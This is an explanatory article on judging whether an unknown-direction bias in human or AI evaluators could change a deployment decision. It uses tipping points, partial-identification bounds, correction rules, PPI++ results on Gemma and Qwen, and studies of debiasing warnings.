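A developer who can't find out which way the evaluators lean may not need to know. Evaluations usually serve a decision, such as which of two systems to use or whether a system is good enough to release, and a bias matters only if it is large enough to change that decision. Sensitivity analysis tests this by recomputing the conclusion for every bias thought possible. The procedure has five steps:

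1. Name the decision and the result that would reverse it.
2. State the range of biases thought possible, in both directions if the direction is unknown.
3. Recompute the result over the whole range.
4. Report the tipping point, the smallest bias that would reverse the decision.
5. Judge whether a bias that large is plausible.

If the decision is the same over the whole range, the developer can act on it without correcting anything. Otherwise, the developer at least learns what to measure next.

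### Choosing between two systems

Suppose evaluators score system A at 0.62 and system B at 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer will use whichever is better. If the evaluators are too lenient or too harsh by the same amount on both systems, the bias cancels out and the difference between the systems is 0.07, however large the bias is.

The trouble comes from biases that differ between the systems, for example because A writes in a more confident style. If the evaluators overrate A by b_A and B by b_B, with negative values for underrating, the true gap is

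0.07 − (b_A − b_B)

Suppose each score could be off by up to 0.03 in either direction. The true gap would be as small as 0.01 if evaluators overrate A and underrate B by 0.03 each, and as large as 0.13 if they do the reverse. A is ahead over the whole range, so the developer should choose A. The tipping point is an error of 0.035 in each score, half the reported gap, because overrating A and underrating B by that much would mean that both systems have a true score of 0.585.

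Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) derive the same condition for AI agents in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, where a developer has corrected the agents' success rates with one set of error rates. The ranking of two agents reverses exactly when their remaining biases differ, in the worse agent's favour, by more than the true gap in success rates.

The tipping point depends on how the two biases may be related:

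| Assumption about the two biases | True gap if each is at most 0.03 | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.07 | None |
| Same direction, sizes may differ | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Each in either direction | 0.01 to 0.13 | 0.035 |

In the middle row, the developer knows that the evaluators lean the same way on both systems, but not whether they are lenient or strict. Knowing that much doubles the tipping point, because the worst case is now a full error on one system and none on the other. Evidence that evaluators treat the two systems alike can therefore be more useful than evidence about the direction of their bias.

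Sampling error reduces the margin. If the 95% confidence interval for the reported gap runs from 0.03 to 0.11, a cautious developer uses the lower end, 0.03, and the tipping point for biases in either direction falls from 0.035 to 0.015. More evaluations would raise the tipping point towards 0.035 but not above it.

When the scores are approval rates, a bias shared by both systems doesn't cancel exactly. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems before release, considers an AI judge that has the same hit rate and correct-rejection rate on both systems. Such a judge multiplies the true difference between them by a constant less than 1. With the paper's values of 0.90 and 0.95, that constant is 0.85, so a reported gap of 0.07 corresponds to a true gap of about 0.08, and the better system still scores higher.

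If these rates differ between the systems, the errors no longer rescale both systems' approval rates in the same way. Suppose 60% of each system's outputs are good, but the evaluators recognise 95% of A's good outputs and only 85% of B's. Even if they correctly reject bad outputs at the same rate for both systems, A's approval rate will be 0.06 higher. Two equally good systems could therefore show most of a gap like the one in the example.

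### Judging one system against a standard

With a single system there is no second score to cancel any of the bias. Suppose a panel approves 60% of a system's outputs, and the developer will release the system if at least half of its outputs are really good. The developer believes that the panel's hit rate, h, lies between 0.80 and 0.95 and its correct-rejection rate, r, between 0.70 and 0.90. Applying the inverse formula, t = (p + r − 1)/(h + r − 1), at the ends of both ranges gives these true shares of good outputs:

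| | r = 0.70 | r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| h = 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

Checking the four corners is enough to find the lowest and highest estimates, because over these ranges the estimate always falls as h rises and rises as r rises. The true share lies between 0.46 and 0.71, so the panel may be overstating quality by up to 0.14 or understating it by up to 0.11, and the direction of its error remains unknown. In the top left corner, where the panel is least accurate, its two kinds of error cancel, so the reported rate equals the true share.

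Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the standard. At every value in the range, the system would fail if the developer required 75% good outputs and pass if the developer required 40%. The developer's standard of 50% falls inside the range, so the unknown bias could still change the decision.

With two unknown rates, the tipping point is a line, h − r = 0.20, found by setting t to 0.5 in the formula. Releasing the system is a mistake only if the hit rate h exceeds the correct-rejection rate r by more than 0.20. Within the stated ranges, that requires both h above 0.90 and r below 0.75. The developer can therefore settle the decision by showing either that r is at least 0.75, which takes trusted labels on bad outputs, or that h is at most 0.90.

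As with two systems, sampling error widens the range. If the 60% came from 400 outputs, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.55 to 0.65, and the true share could be from 0.39 to 0.78. Judging more outputs can narrow this range to 0.46 to 0.71, but no further.

### Manski's bounds and Rosenbaum's tipping point

The practice of reporting a range goes back to the economist Charles Manski, who studied what researchers can learn from missing or unreliable data. He proposed reporting every value consistent with the data and a few defensible assumptions, instead of adding a stronger assumption to get one number. Economists call this partial identification.

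Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, apply it to panels of AI judges. They first show that if the analyst assumes nothing about the judges' accuracy, the true share of good outputs could be anything from 0 to 1, because the judges might approve good and bad outputs at the same rate, which would make their votes uninformative. An interval that contains the truth 95% of the time must then run from 0 to 1 in at least 90% of samples. Assuming that the judges approve good outputs at least as often as bad ones doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal.

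Minimum accuracy rates do help. If the hit rate is at least a and the correct-rejection rate at least b, and the panel approves a share p, then

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ t ≤ p/a

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. At the lower limit the panel approves every good output, so all its mistakes are wrongful approvals. At the upper limit it rejects every bad output, so all its mistakes are wrongful rejections. For the panel that approves 60%, with a = 0.80 and b = 0.70, the true share lies between 0.43 and 0.75. The earlier range was 0.46 to 0.71, so most of the information came from the minimum rates, and the claim that the panel is not too accurate added little.

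These limits hold however strongly the evaluators' errors are correlated, so an analyst can use them when the concern is shared bias. Chen and colleagues drop the usual assumption of independent errors because AI models share training data and training methods.

An analyst with several evaluators can compute a range for each and keep only the values that fall in every range. Suppose a second panel, with both rates at least 0.90, approves 50% of the same outputs. Its range is 0.44 to 0.56, which lies inside the first panel's range. If two ranges do not overlap, at least one of the minimum rates must be wrong. To compute separate ranges, the analyst must know which evaluator gave each vote. In Chen and colleagues' example with three AI models labelling toxic text, setting separate accuracy limits for each model made the range about half as wide as using only the number of votes did.

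Manski's approach also works when trusted labels cover only some kinds of output. In a simulated example by Ameur and colleagues, 44.5% of an agent's attempts were successes on kinds of task with labels, and another 20% were on a kind without usable labels. The overall success rate would be 0.445 if all of that 20% failed and 0.645 if all succeeded. The true rate, 0.525, lay inside this range. Assuming that the AI judge was as accurate on the other attempts as on the short attempts gave an estimate of 0.431, below the lowest possible value.

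The tipping point comes from research that compares treated and untreated people without assigning them at random, where an unrecorded difference between the groups might explain the result. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's analysis of such studies limits how far the odds of treatment may differ between two people who look the same in the records. The analyst starts by assuming no difference, raises the limit until the conclusion no longer holds, and reports the value at which that happened. An analyst of evaluations can likewise report how large a hidden bias would have to be to overturn the conclusion, even without knowing its actual size.

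### Methods that build in limits on the judge's error

Several methods published in 2026 build limits on an AI judge's errors into the evaluation. They use these limits for different purposes, and only some of the methods help when the direction of bias is unknown.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on an AI judge's error rates to get a steadier estimate of how often a model fails. The method uses a small set of outputs with both human and AI labels and a much larger set with only AI labels. It first computes a 75% credible interval for each of the judge's error rates from the small set, which is a range that contains the rate with 75% probability given the labels. It then finds the failure rate and error rates that best explain all the data, while keeping the error rates within those intervals.

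The method assumes that the intervals contain the true rates, or nearly do. The theory covers only the simpler case where the analyst fixes each rate at a single value. The estimate then varies less than one without constraints if the values are correct, but if they are wrong, it has a bias that more data doesn't remove. The lower variance can outweigh this bias only when there are few labels.

The theory also implies that, for a model that fails 5% of the time, a small error in the assumed hit rate distorts the result 19 times as much as an equal error in the assumed correct-rejection rate, because good outputs outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1.

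In tests on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a chatbot, the constraints lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Setting separate limits based on how confident the AI judge was lowered the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

These intervals are too narrow for a sensitivity analysis, because two independent 75% intervals both contain the true rates only 56% of the time. Shen and colleagues can accept that because they want one estimate with a low average error, but a developer checking whether a decision could be wrong needs intervals that rarely miss the true rates.

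In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) study how a developer can decide whether to certify that a model's failure rate is below some tolerance, while limiting the chance of certifying a model whose failure rate isn't. They first convert the tolerance into the failure rate that the AI judge would report for a model exactly at the limit. For example, if the tolerance is 25% and the judge's h and r are both 0.90, the judge would correctly flag 90% of the failures and wrongly flag 10% of the good outputs. It would therefore report a failure rate of 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75, or 30%.

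The second step is to lower this figure to allow for sampling error, including the error in estimating h and r from a small number of human labels. Suppose there are 100 labelled outputs, 25 of them failures, and 10,000 that only the AI judge has rated. To keep the risk of false certification at 5%, the developer certifies the model only if the AI judge flags fewer than about 25% of its outputs. About 98% of the variance behind this safety margin comes from the 100 labelled outputs, so another 10,000 AI judgments would hardly reduce the margin.

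The risk of false certification is guaranteed to stay at the chosen level, apart from an approximation error that shrinks as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation may be poor when there are very few labels or failures are very rare. The guarantee assumes that the AI judge makes errors at the same rates on both sets of outputs. It also assumes that the human labels are correct, so labels that are too lenient will make the certificate too lenient as well.

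In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, the method broadly kept the false certification rate at the intended 5%. It certified more of the models that deserved it than a test on the human labels alone did, but only when the AI judge was good enough, which can be a demanding requirement. By the paper's formula, the AI judge in this example would improve on the human labels if the model's true failure rate were 20%, but not if it were 15%. Methods that use human labels to correct the AI judge's average, without estimating h and r, usually did better still.

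A third approach limits how far irrelevant changes can move the scores. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, measure how much an AI judge's scores change when, for example, another model reformats the answers without changing their content. They then pull all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. This guarantees that a randomly chosen change of the measured kind has only a small probability, such as 1%, of moving the scores by more than a set tolerance.

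The guarantee needs no human labels, but it covers an unknown bias only if that bias has no larger an effect than the measured ones. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult chatbot questions, the adjusted scores from four AI judges correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The strictness of the guarantee in these tests is hard to judge because the paper gives the tolerance as 0.5 in some places and 0.05 in others.

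This method helps less with choosing between two systems than its title suggests. Its guarantee comes from pulling the scores together and would hold without any noise, since the formula sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum. Halving every score's distance from the centre halves the bias, but it also halves the gap between A and B. In the first example, the reported gap would be 0.035 and each bias at most 0.015, and the bias would be exactly as close to reversing the ranking as before. Feuer and colleagues make no claim about absolute accuracy, and an AI judge that is equally lenient on every version of an answer would show no sensitivity.

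All three methods were developed for AI judges. The algebra in *Noisy but Valid* would also work for a human panel, under the same conditions as the inverse formula.

### Where the range comes from

The range of possible bias can itself be a guess. A developer who doesn't know the bias and writes down ±0.03 may only have replaced one unsupported number with two. To avoid this, the developer can take the limits from evidence outside the ratings under analysis. Ameur and colleagues, who face the same problem when they limit how correlated AI judges' errors may be, accept three sources for the limit: human labels, tests in which the researcher deliberately alters the material, and a range that the analyst has registered in advance.

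Trusted labels give the most direct limits. Suppose the panel approves 45 of 50 outputs with a trusted label of "good" and rejects 40 of 50 with a trusted label of "bad". The 95% confidence intervals are 0.79 to 0.96 for the hit rate and 0.67 to 0.89 for the correct-rejection rate, close to the ranges in the release example. With four times as many labels and the same proportions, the intervals shrink to 0.85 to 0.93 and 0.74 to 0.85. An approval rate of 60% would then imply a true share between 0.50 and 0.64, just enough to support the release. (To be 95% sure that both intervals contain the true rates, the developer would need slightly wider ones, at about 97.5% each, and the lower end would slip below half again.)

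Limits measured on one kind of output can be badly wrong for another. AgentRewardBench contains attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on websites, with verdicts from both experts and AI judges. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of it, which they did not rerun, in which three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest attempts but only 18% to 48% among the longest. A range based on the short attempts would have excluded the true value for the long ones. It is safer to measure each kind of output separately, or to allow any value for the kinds without labels, as in the example of the uncovered 20%.

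Deliberately altering answers, for example by making paired versions or inserting errors, is cheaper than getting trusted labels, but it sets limits on the bias only for the features tested.

A range fixed in advance rests on judgment, and its main merit is that the developer cannot adjust it after seeing the scores. A developer who had already seen a reported gap of 0.07 would be tempted to set the limit at 0.03 and call a bias of 0.04 implausible.

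The tipping point avoids most of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on the range. It is 0.035, which follows from the two reported scores and the assumption that each may be wrong in either direction. The developer can publish it without claiming to know how large the bias is. A reader who thinks an error of 0.035 on each system is far-fetched can use it, and so can a reader who has seen larger errors. Both still have to accept the assumption about direction, so the developer should also publish the tipping point for biases that share a direction, which is 0.07.

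Someone must judge whether a bias of that size is plausible, and comparing it with measured biases makes the judgment less arbitrary. In the same analysis of AgentRewardBench, correcting each agent's success rate with error rates measured on the other agents left biases ranging from −0.186 to +0.097. If such biases were typical, a reported gap of 0.07 between two agents would be very weak evidence that the higher-scoring agent was better.

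Human panels' judgments can also shift by several points. In one of Shi and colleagues' AI-assisted groups, accuracy on detailed unsafe plans was 8.5 points lower than without help. If half the plans were unsafe, that difference alone would raise the approval rate by about 0.04, which is more than half of a 0.07 gap but not enough to reverse it.

If a developer has no defensible range for the error and no comparable measurements, Ameur and colleagues recommend showing how the result changes as the assumed error grows, without declaring either system the winner.

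## Deciding whether to correct, and by how much

If a plausible bias could reverse the decision, the developer has to choose whether to correct the scores. If evaluators score outputs 0.3 points too low and the developer, believing them lenient, subtracts another 0.3, the scores end up 0.6 points too low. How sure the developer needs to be about the direction of the bias before correcting depends on how fast the harm from an error grows with its size.

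### The risk of correcting the wrong way

Suppose the developer knows the size of the shared bias, m, but not its sign. The evaluators are lenient with probability q, in which case the bias is +m; otherwise they are strict and the bias is −m. The developer subtracts a correction, c, from every score. This leaves an error of m − c if the evaluators are lenient and −(m + c) if they are strict.

Statisticians often weigh errors by squaring them, so that an error twice as large counts four times as much. The expected squared error is then

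q(m − c)² + (1 − q)(m + c)² = m² − 2(2q − 1)mc + c²

With no correction, the expected squared error is m². Full correction, c = m, leaves no error if the evaluators are lenient and an error of 2m if they are strict, so its expected squared error is 4(1 − q)m², where q is the probability that they are lenient. A correct guess removes m² from the squared error, but a wrong guess adds 3m², so full correction reduces the expected squared error only if q is greater than 3/4, which means the developer needs odds better than three to one that the evaluators are lenient.

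A smaller correction needs less confidence. The expected error is lowest at c = (2q − 1)m, and if q is above 1/2, any positive correction below 2(2q − 1)m is better than none. The last three columns of the table give expected squared errors in units of m²:

| Probability of leniency (q) | Best correction | No correction | Full correction | Best correction's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
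| 0.60 | 0.2m | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.5m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.8m | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 1.00 | m | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 0.6, the best correction reduces the expected squared error by only 4%, while full correction increases it by 60%. Any correction larger than 0.4m increases the expected squared error.

The developer will rarely know q exactly. For any positive correction, the expected error falls as q rises, so a developer who is sure only that q is at least 0.6 can subtract 0.2m and do at least as well as the table shows. If q could be on either side of 1/2, the cautious choice is not to correct.

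The bias may also be larger in one direction than in the other. Under squared error, the best correction is to subtract the average of the possible biases, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 60% chance that evaluators are strict by 0.1 points and a 40% chance that they are lenient by 0.4. The average bias is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = +0.10, so the developer should subtract 0.10 from every score even though the evaluators are probably strict. Adding 0.1 to every score to correct for the more likely direction would raise the expected squared error to 0.10, from 0.07 with no correction.

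### Absolute error and the worst case

The threshold of 3/4 comes from squaring the errors. If the cost of an error is simply proportional to its size, the expected cost for any correction between 0 and m is

q(m − c) + (1 − q)(m + c) = m − (2q − 1)c

The expected absolute error falls as c rises whenever q is above 1/2, so full correction is best whenever leniency is more likely than strictness. At q = 0.6, full correction lowers the expected absolute error from m to 0.8m. The same belief about the evaluators can therefore justify either a full correction or almost none, depending on how error is measured. Absolute error suits a developer for whom one error of 0.6 is no worse than two errors of 0.3, and squared error suits one for whom the single larger error is worse. Both measures treat leniency and strictness as equally bad, which is wrong if approving a bad output does more damage than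 rejecting a good one.

Sometimes the developer has no basis for a probability and can give only a range for the bias. If the range runs from −m to +m, subtracting c from the scores makes the largest possible error m + |c|, so a developer who wants to limit the worst case should leave the scores alone. If the range is not centered on zero, subtracting its midpoint minimizes the largest possible error. For a bias between −0.1 and +0.3, subtracting 0.1 reduces that error from 0.3 to 0.2.

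### Corrections estimated from a few trusted labels

With trusted labels, the developer can estimate the bias and subtract the estimate. As before, let b be the true bias, s the spread of the differences between ordinary and trusted scores, and n the number of labels. Subtracting the estimate replaces a squared bias of b² with the estimate's squared error, which averages s²/n. The correction therefore helps only if the bias is larger than s/√n, one standard error of the estimate.

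Suppose the bias is 0.2 and the spread is 1, so the squared bias is 0.04. Ten labels estimate the bias with an average squared error of 0.10, so correcting more than doubles the squared error, even though the estimate has the right sign 74% of the time. Correcting breaks even at 25 labels, and with 100 labels the squared error falls to 0.01. Waiting for 95% confidence in the sign would be too strict here, because that takes 68 labels.

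A developer with few labels can subtract only part of the estimated bias. If biases on similar tasks vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ, the best fraction to subtract with n labels is τ²/(τ² + s²/n). With τ = 0.2 and s = 1, that fraction is 29% with ten labels, 50% with 25 and 80% with 100.

Approval rates need the inverse formula, which has a similar weakness. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites Greiner (2003), who studied the formula's use in estimating how common a disease is. Greiner found, by mathematical approximation and simulation, that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. The formula removes the bias, but dividing by h + r − 1 magnifies the sampling error.

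When 70% of outputs are good, a panel with h = 0.9 and r = 0.7 reports 72% on average, a bias of only 0.02. If it judges 100 outputs, the root mean squared error is 0.049 for the raw rate and 0.075 for the corrected one, even if the developer knows h and r exactly. The panel would have to judge about 900 outputs before correcting reduced the error. If only half of the outputs were good, the bias would be 0.10 and about 43 outputs would be enough.

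The labels can also show a bias that isn't there. Some organisations adjust new estimates using records of past ones, as the UK Department for Transport has done for the cost of large transport projects. *Naive calibration* (2026), an economics paper, points out that past estimates may differ systematically from outcomes because of how cases entered the records, even if nobody's estimates were biased.

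The same thing happens when a developer collects trusted labels only for outputs that scored well. Suppose true quality averages 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores add noise with the same standard deviation but no shared bias. Outputs that score 9 have an average true quality of 8, because many of them scored so high by luck. The developer would conclude that the scores are one point too lenient, and subtracting that point from every score would make unbiased evaluations one point too low. Collecting trusted labels for a random sample of outputs avoids this.

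### Using one correction for two systems

To save on trusted labels, a developer who has measured an AI judge's error rates on an existing system may want to reuse those rates for a new one. Fiedler studied what happens when the judge doesn't treat the two systems alike. If the developer applies the same h and r to systems A and B, the corrected gap between them is

(p_B − p_A)/(h + r − 1)

where p_A and p_B are the raw approval rates. For any judge that is better than chance but imperfect, the denominator is between 0 and 1. The correction therefore always enlarges the gap and never changes its sign, so it cannot repair a ranking that the judge has got wrong. When the judge has the same error rates on both systems, enlarging the gap is right, because those errors had shrunk it. When the rates differ, the correction also enlarges the part of the gap that came from unequal treatment.

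In Fiedler's simulations, system B was truly better than system A by 0.05, and the judge's h + r − 1 was 0.3 on system A. When the judge was equally accurate on both systems, raw scores understated B's advantage. As the judge became more accurate on B, the shared correction grew worse. When h + r − 1 was 0.3 higher on B than on A, the corrected gap was further from the true gap than the raw one was, and its confidence intervals contained the true gap less often.

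An invented example with similar values shows how large the error can be. Suppose 70% of A's outputs and 75% of B's are good, and h and r are both 0.65 on A and 0.80 on B. The raw approval rates are then 0.56 and 0.65, a gap of 0.09. Using A's error rates for both systems widens the gap to 0.30 and implies that all of B's outputs are good.

Fiedler then tested the shared correction on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with an answer key. The systems were two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. An AI judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct one. The correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Gemma were a newcomer without any. On biology questions Gemma was the better model, but both the raw and the corrected scores put it well behind:

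| Biology questions | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0.766 | 0.718 | +0.048 | |
| Raw scores | 0.699 | 0.826 | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 0.244 | 0.577 | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. This gave the raw gap the wrong sign, and the correction more than doubled its error, from 0.175 to 0.378. The whole confidence interval was negative, so a developer who trusted it would have been confident that the wrong model was better. A second AI judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed the same pattern, with a raw gap of −0.115 and a corrected gap of −0.218.

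Fiedler recommends estimating h + r − 1 separately for each system before sharing a correction. In biology, the estimates were 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear sign that the two should not share one. But the check can miss smaller differences. On mathematics questions, the confidence interval for the difference between the two estimates included zero. Yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 0.089 when the two models were almost exactly equal, and the confidence interval for that gap again excluded zero. The check also needs labels for both systems, which removes much of the saving from sharing a correction.

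A human panel could fail in the same way. If people can follow one system's explanations more easily, they may recognise more of its good answers, and the panel's error rates measured on that system will be wrong for the other.

### Making people more sceptical of AI answers

A developer can also correct for bias by changing how evaluators work instead of adjusting their scores. For example, people who believe an AI system is probably right may favour information that supports its answers, which is a form of confirmation bias. An intervention that makes them more sceptical can lead them to reject correct answers as well as wrong ones.

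In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, so most participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, but participants knew only that it was correct most of the time. They estimated how likely each option was to be right, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

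The lists did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, against 74% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have been right 75% of the time. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it.

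In an exploratory analysis, people with the lists gained less confidence in GPT-4's right answers than people without them, but just as much confidence in its wrong answers. Specialists later judged that only 39% of the suggested questions for the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes an earlier experiment that tried showing people both sides of the question. Each of 192 online workers answered four questions of the same kinds after a conversation with GPT-3.5, whose initial answer was right on three of the four. Before the conversation, half of them read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each option.

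Reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. On average, participants who read them multiplied the odds they gave to its answer by about 3, compared with about 5 for the others. The effects on their judgments were mixed:

| Measure | Effect of showing both sides |
|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | Higher (p < 0.001, exploratory analysis) |
| Accuracy when the model was right | No corresponding loss found |
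| Accuracy overall | 73% against 69%, no significant benefit |
| Error in stated probabilities (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.376 against 0.329, significantly worse |

The gain applied to only a quarter of the questions, which helps explain why it hardly showed overall. The Brier scores were worse because people became less confident in a model that was usually right. The lack of a loss on right answers is encouraging but may not hold elsewhere. Recchia and colleagues note that Kenton and colleagues (2024) did find a loss when weaker AI models judged arguments from both sides instead of one.

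Suppose an intervention makes people more sceptical, so that they reject an extra share x of a model's wrong answers and an extra share y of its right ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, accuracy changes by 0.25x − 0.75y, so the intervention improves accuracy only if x is more than three times y. If the model is right 95% of the time, x must be more than 19 times y. An intervention that helped with an older model could therefore reduce accuracy with a better one, even if people responded to it in the same way.

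### Evaluators who correct their own judgments

Developers could also warn evaluators about a bias and let them correct for it themselves. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed experiments of this kind in a 1994 article on "mental contamination", their term for unwanted influences on judgment that people cannot notice or control. Their summary, reproduced by the economics website Econlib (2010), describes results that seemed to contradict one another. Warned people removed the bias in some studies but corrected too little, too much or not at all in others.

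In Duane Wegener and Richard Petty's "flexible correction model", people correct their judgments only if they look for a bias, believe they have found one, have a theory of its direction and size, and are willing and able to act on that theory. Their correction follows the theory whether or not it is true, so they will overcorrect if they overestimate the bias and make it worse if they have its direction wrong.

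Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, tested this by having Ohio State University students read a speech in favour of compulsory final exams by a speaker who had either praised or insulted them in an interview. In the first experiment, with 120 students, those given no warning agreed somewhat more with the speech if the speaker had praised them. Among students warned not to let their opinion of the speaker affect their ratings, this difference reversed slightly.

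The second experiment, with 56 students, included a condition with almost no bias to remove. Some students learned that the exams might start the next year, which gave them a reason to read the arguments closely. Without a warning, they rated the proposal about equally whoever made it (9.0 for the likable speaker and 8.4 for the dislikable one). Others had less reason to pay attention, because the exams were ten years away, and also had to remember a seven-digit number. Without a warning, they gave the proposal 12.1 when the likable speaker made it and 6.0 when the dislikable one did. After a warning, students in both conditions adjusted in much the same way, and on average they rated the proposal higher when the dislikable speaker made it (11.6 against 9.3). The close readers had corrected for a bias they didn't have and created one in the opposite direction.

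Each group had only about seven students, so this evidence is suggestive, and opinions about a speech differ from ratings of AI outputs. But it suggests a real risk in telling evaluators to beware of long or confident answers. Careful evaluators who were already ignoring length might start to mark long answers down. A warning may also do nothing when feelings are strong. Partway through the second experiment, Ohio State lost an important football game to Michigan, where the speaker had once worked. The warning had no effect on the attitudes of students in later sessions, which the researchers analysed separately.

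Warnings to AI judges can also overcorrect. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studied AI judges that favoured answers with citations. When the answer with citations was slightly less specific than the other, GPT-5.5 chose it 50.5% of the time. Increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations reduced this to zero. The judges could still tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but they began to declare ties between answers that differed in the quality of their reasoning. Two human annotators had confirmed most of those differences, both preferring the answer without citations in 91 of the 100 main test pairs.

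Hiding the citations worked better. An AI model first put both answers into a common form that kept their reasoning and support but removed the citation display, and a judge then compared the results. The judges chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of these harder pairs. Hiding a feature also helps a developer who doesn't know which way evaluators lean, because evaluators cannot favour or penalise a feature they don't see. It is suitable only if the feature is irrelevant to quality, and Zhao and colleagues point out that citations are sometimes part of what makes an answer good.

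### When correcting is better than leaving the scores alone

Leaving the scores uncorrected is the same as choosing a correction of c = 0. This minimizes expected squared error only if the plausible biases average to zero, and often they don't. Raw scores were misleading in all four of Fiedler's main comparisons, which covered mathematics and biology with two AI judges each. In mathematics, the raw scores put Gemma about 0.04 behind when the models were practically equal.

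The best results came from a method called PPI++, which corrects each system with labels from its own outputs. It starts with the share of labelled outputs that are good and adds

λ × (approval rate on new outputs − approval rate on labelled outputs)

With λ = 1, the method subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled outputs from the judge's raw score. With λ = 0, it uses only the labels. The method chooses λ to reduce the variance, and λ shrinks towards zero as the judge becomes less able to distinguish good outputs from bad ones. The inverse formula instead multiplies the judge's results by a larger number as the judge gets worse.

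Fiedler's eight comparisons, including four on law and engineering, show how much the source of the labels matters. Each figure is Gemma's score minus Qwen's, and both corrections used the same total number of trusted labels:

| Subject and AI judge | True gap | Raw scores | Qwen's error rates for both | Labels from each model (PPI++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.009 |
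| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | +0.149 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | +0.137 |
| Law, Mistral Large | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | +0.011 |
| Law, Gemma 4 31B | +0.026 | −0.040 | −0.081 | +0.010 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | +0.044 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 31B | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.029 | +0.055 |
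| Average size of error | | 0.072 | 0.152 | 0.040 |

Correcting each model's scores with its own labels gave a gap closer to the truth than the raw scores did in six of eight comparisons. In the other two, the raw gap was almost exactly right because the judge's errors on the two models happened to cancel. The shared correction was worse than the raw scores in all eight. These results come from one pair of models and two judges, so they are far from independent. PPI++ also exaggerated the gap in biology, where its confidence intervals lay mostly above the true value.

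Correcting is therefore the better choice when the labels come from a random sample of the same system's outputs and the estimated bias is large compared with its standard error. When the bias is near zero, correcting can help little, and Xu and colleagues showed with a simulated judge that correcting for a bias that doesn't exist can make a ranking worse.

Without such labels, the developer may still have some evidence about direction. Suppose an organisation has checked five earlier panels on similar outputs and found four lenient and one strict, all by about m. Taking q as 4/5 would justify full correction, but five panels is a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional way to allow for this, adds one imaginary case of each kind, which gives q = 5/7, or 0.71. Full correction would then have an expected squared error of 1.14m², compared with m² for no correction and 0.82m²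 for subtracting 0.43m.

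## Rules that treat both directions alike

When the evidence about direction is too weak to justify a correction, the developer can still limit the effect of bias by choosing how to combine the evaluations. A symmetric rule treats upward and downward errors alike, so the developer can use it without guessing which way the evaluators lean. If every evaluator's error changed sign, the error in the combined score would change sign and stay the same size. The ordinary average has this property, but a few strongly biased evaluators can move it a long way. Medians, trimmed means and balanced panels can reduce their influence, though each works only if the evaluators' biases follow a certain pattern.

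### Seven evaluators and a true score of 6

The median is the middle score when the scores are in order. A trimmed mean discards the same number of scores from the top and the bottom and averages the rest. Suppose an output deserves a 6, and seven evaluators would all give it a 6 if none of them were biased:

| Biases on the panel | Mean | Mean without the highest and lowest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
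| Two lean up by 3 | 6.86 | 6.60 | 6 |
| Two lean down by 3 | 5.14 | 5.40 | 6 |
| Four lean up by 3 | 7.71 | 7.80 | 9 |
| All lean up by 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

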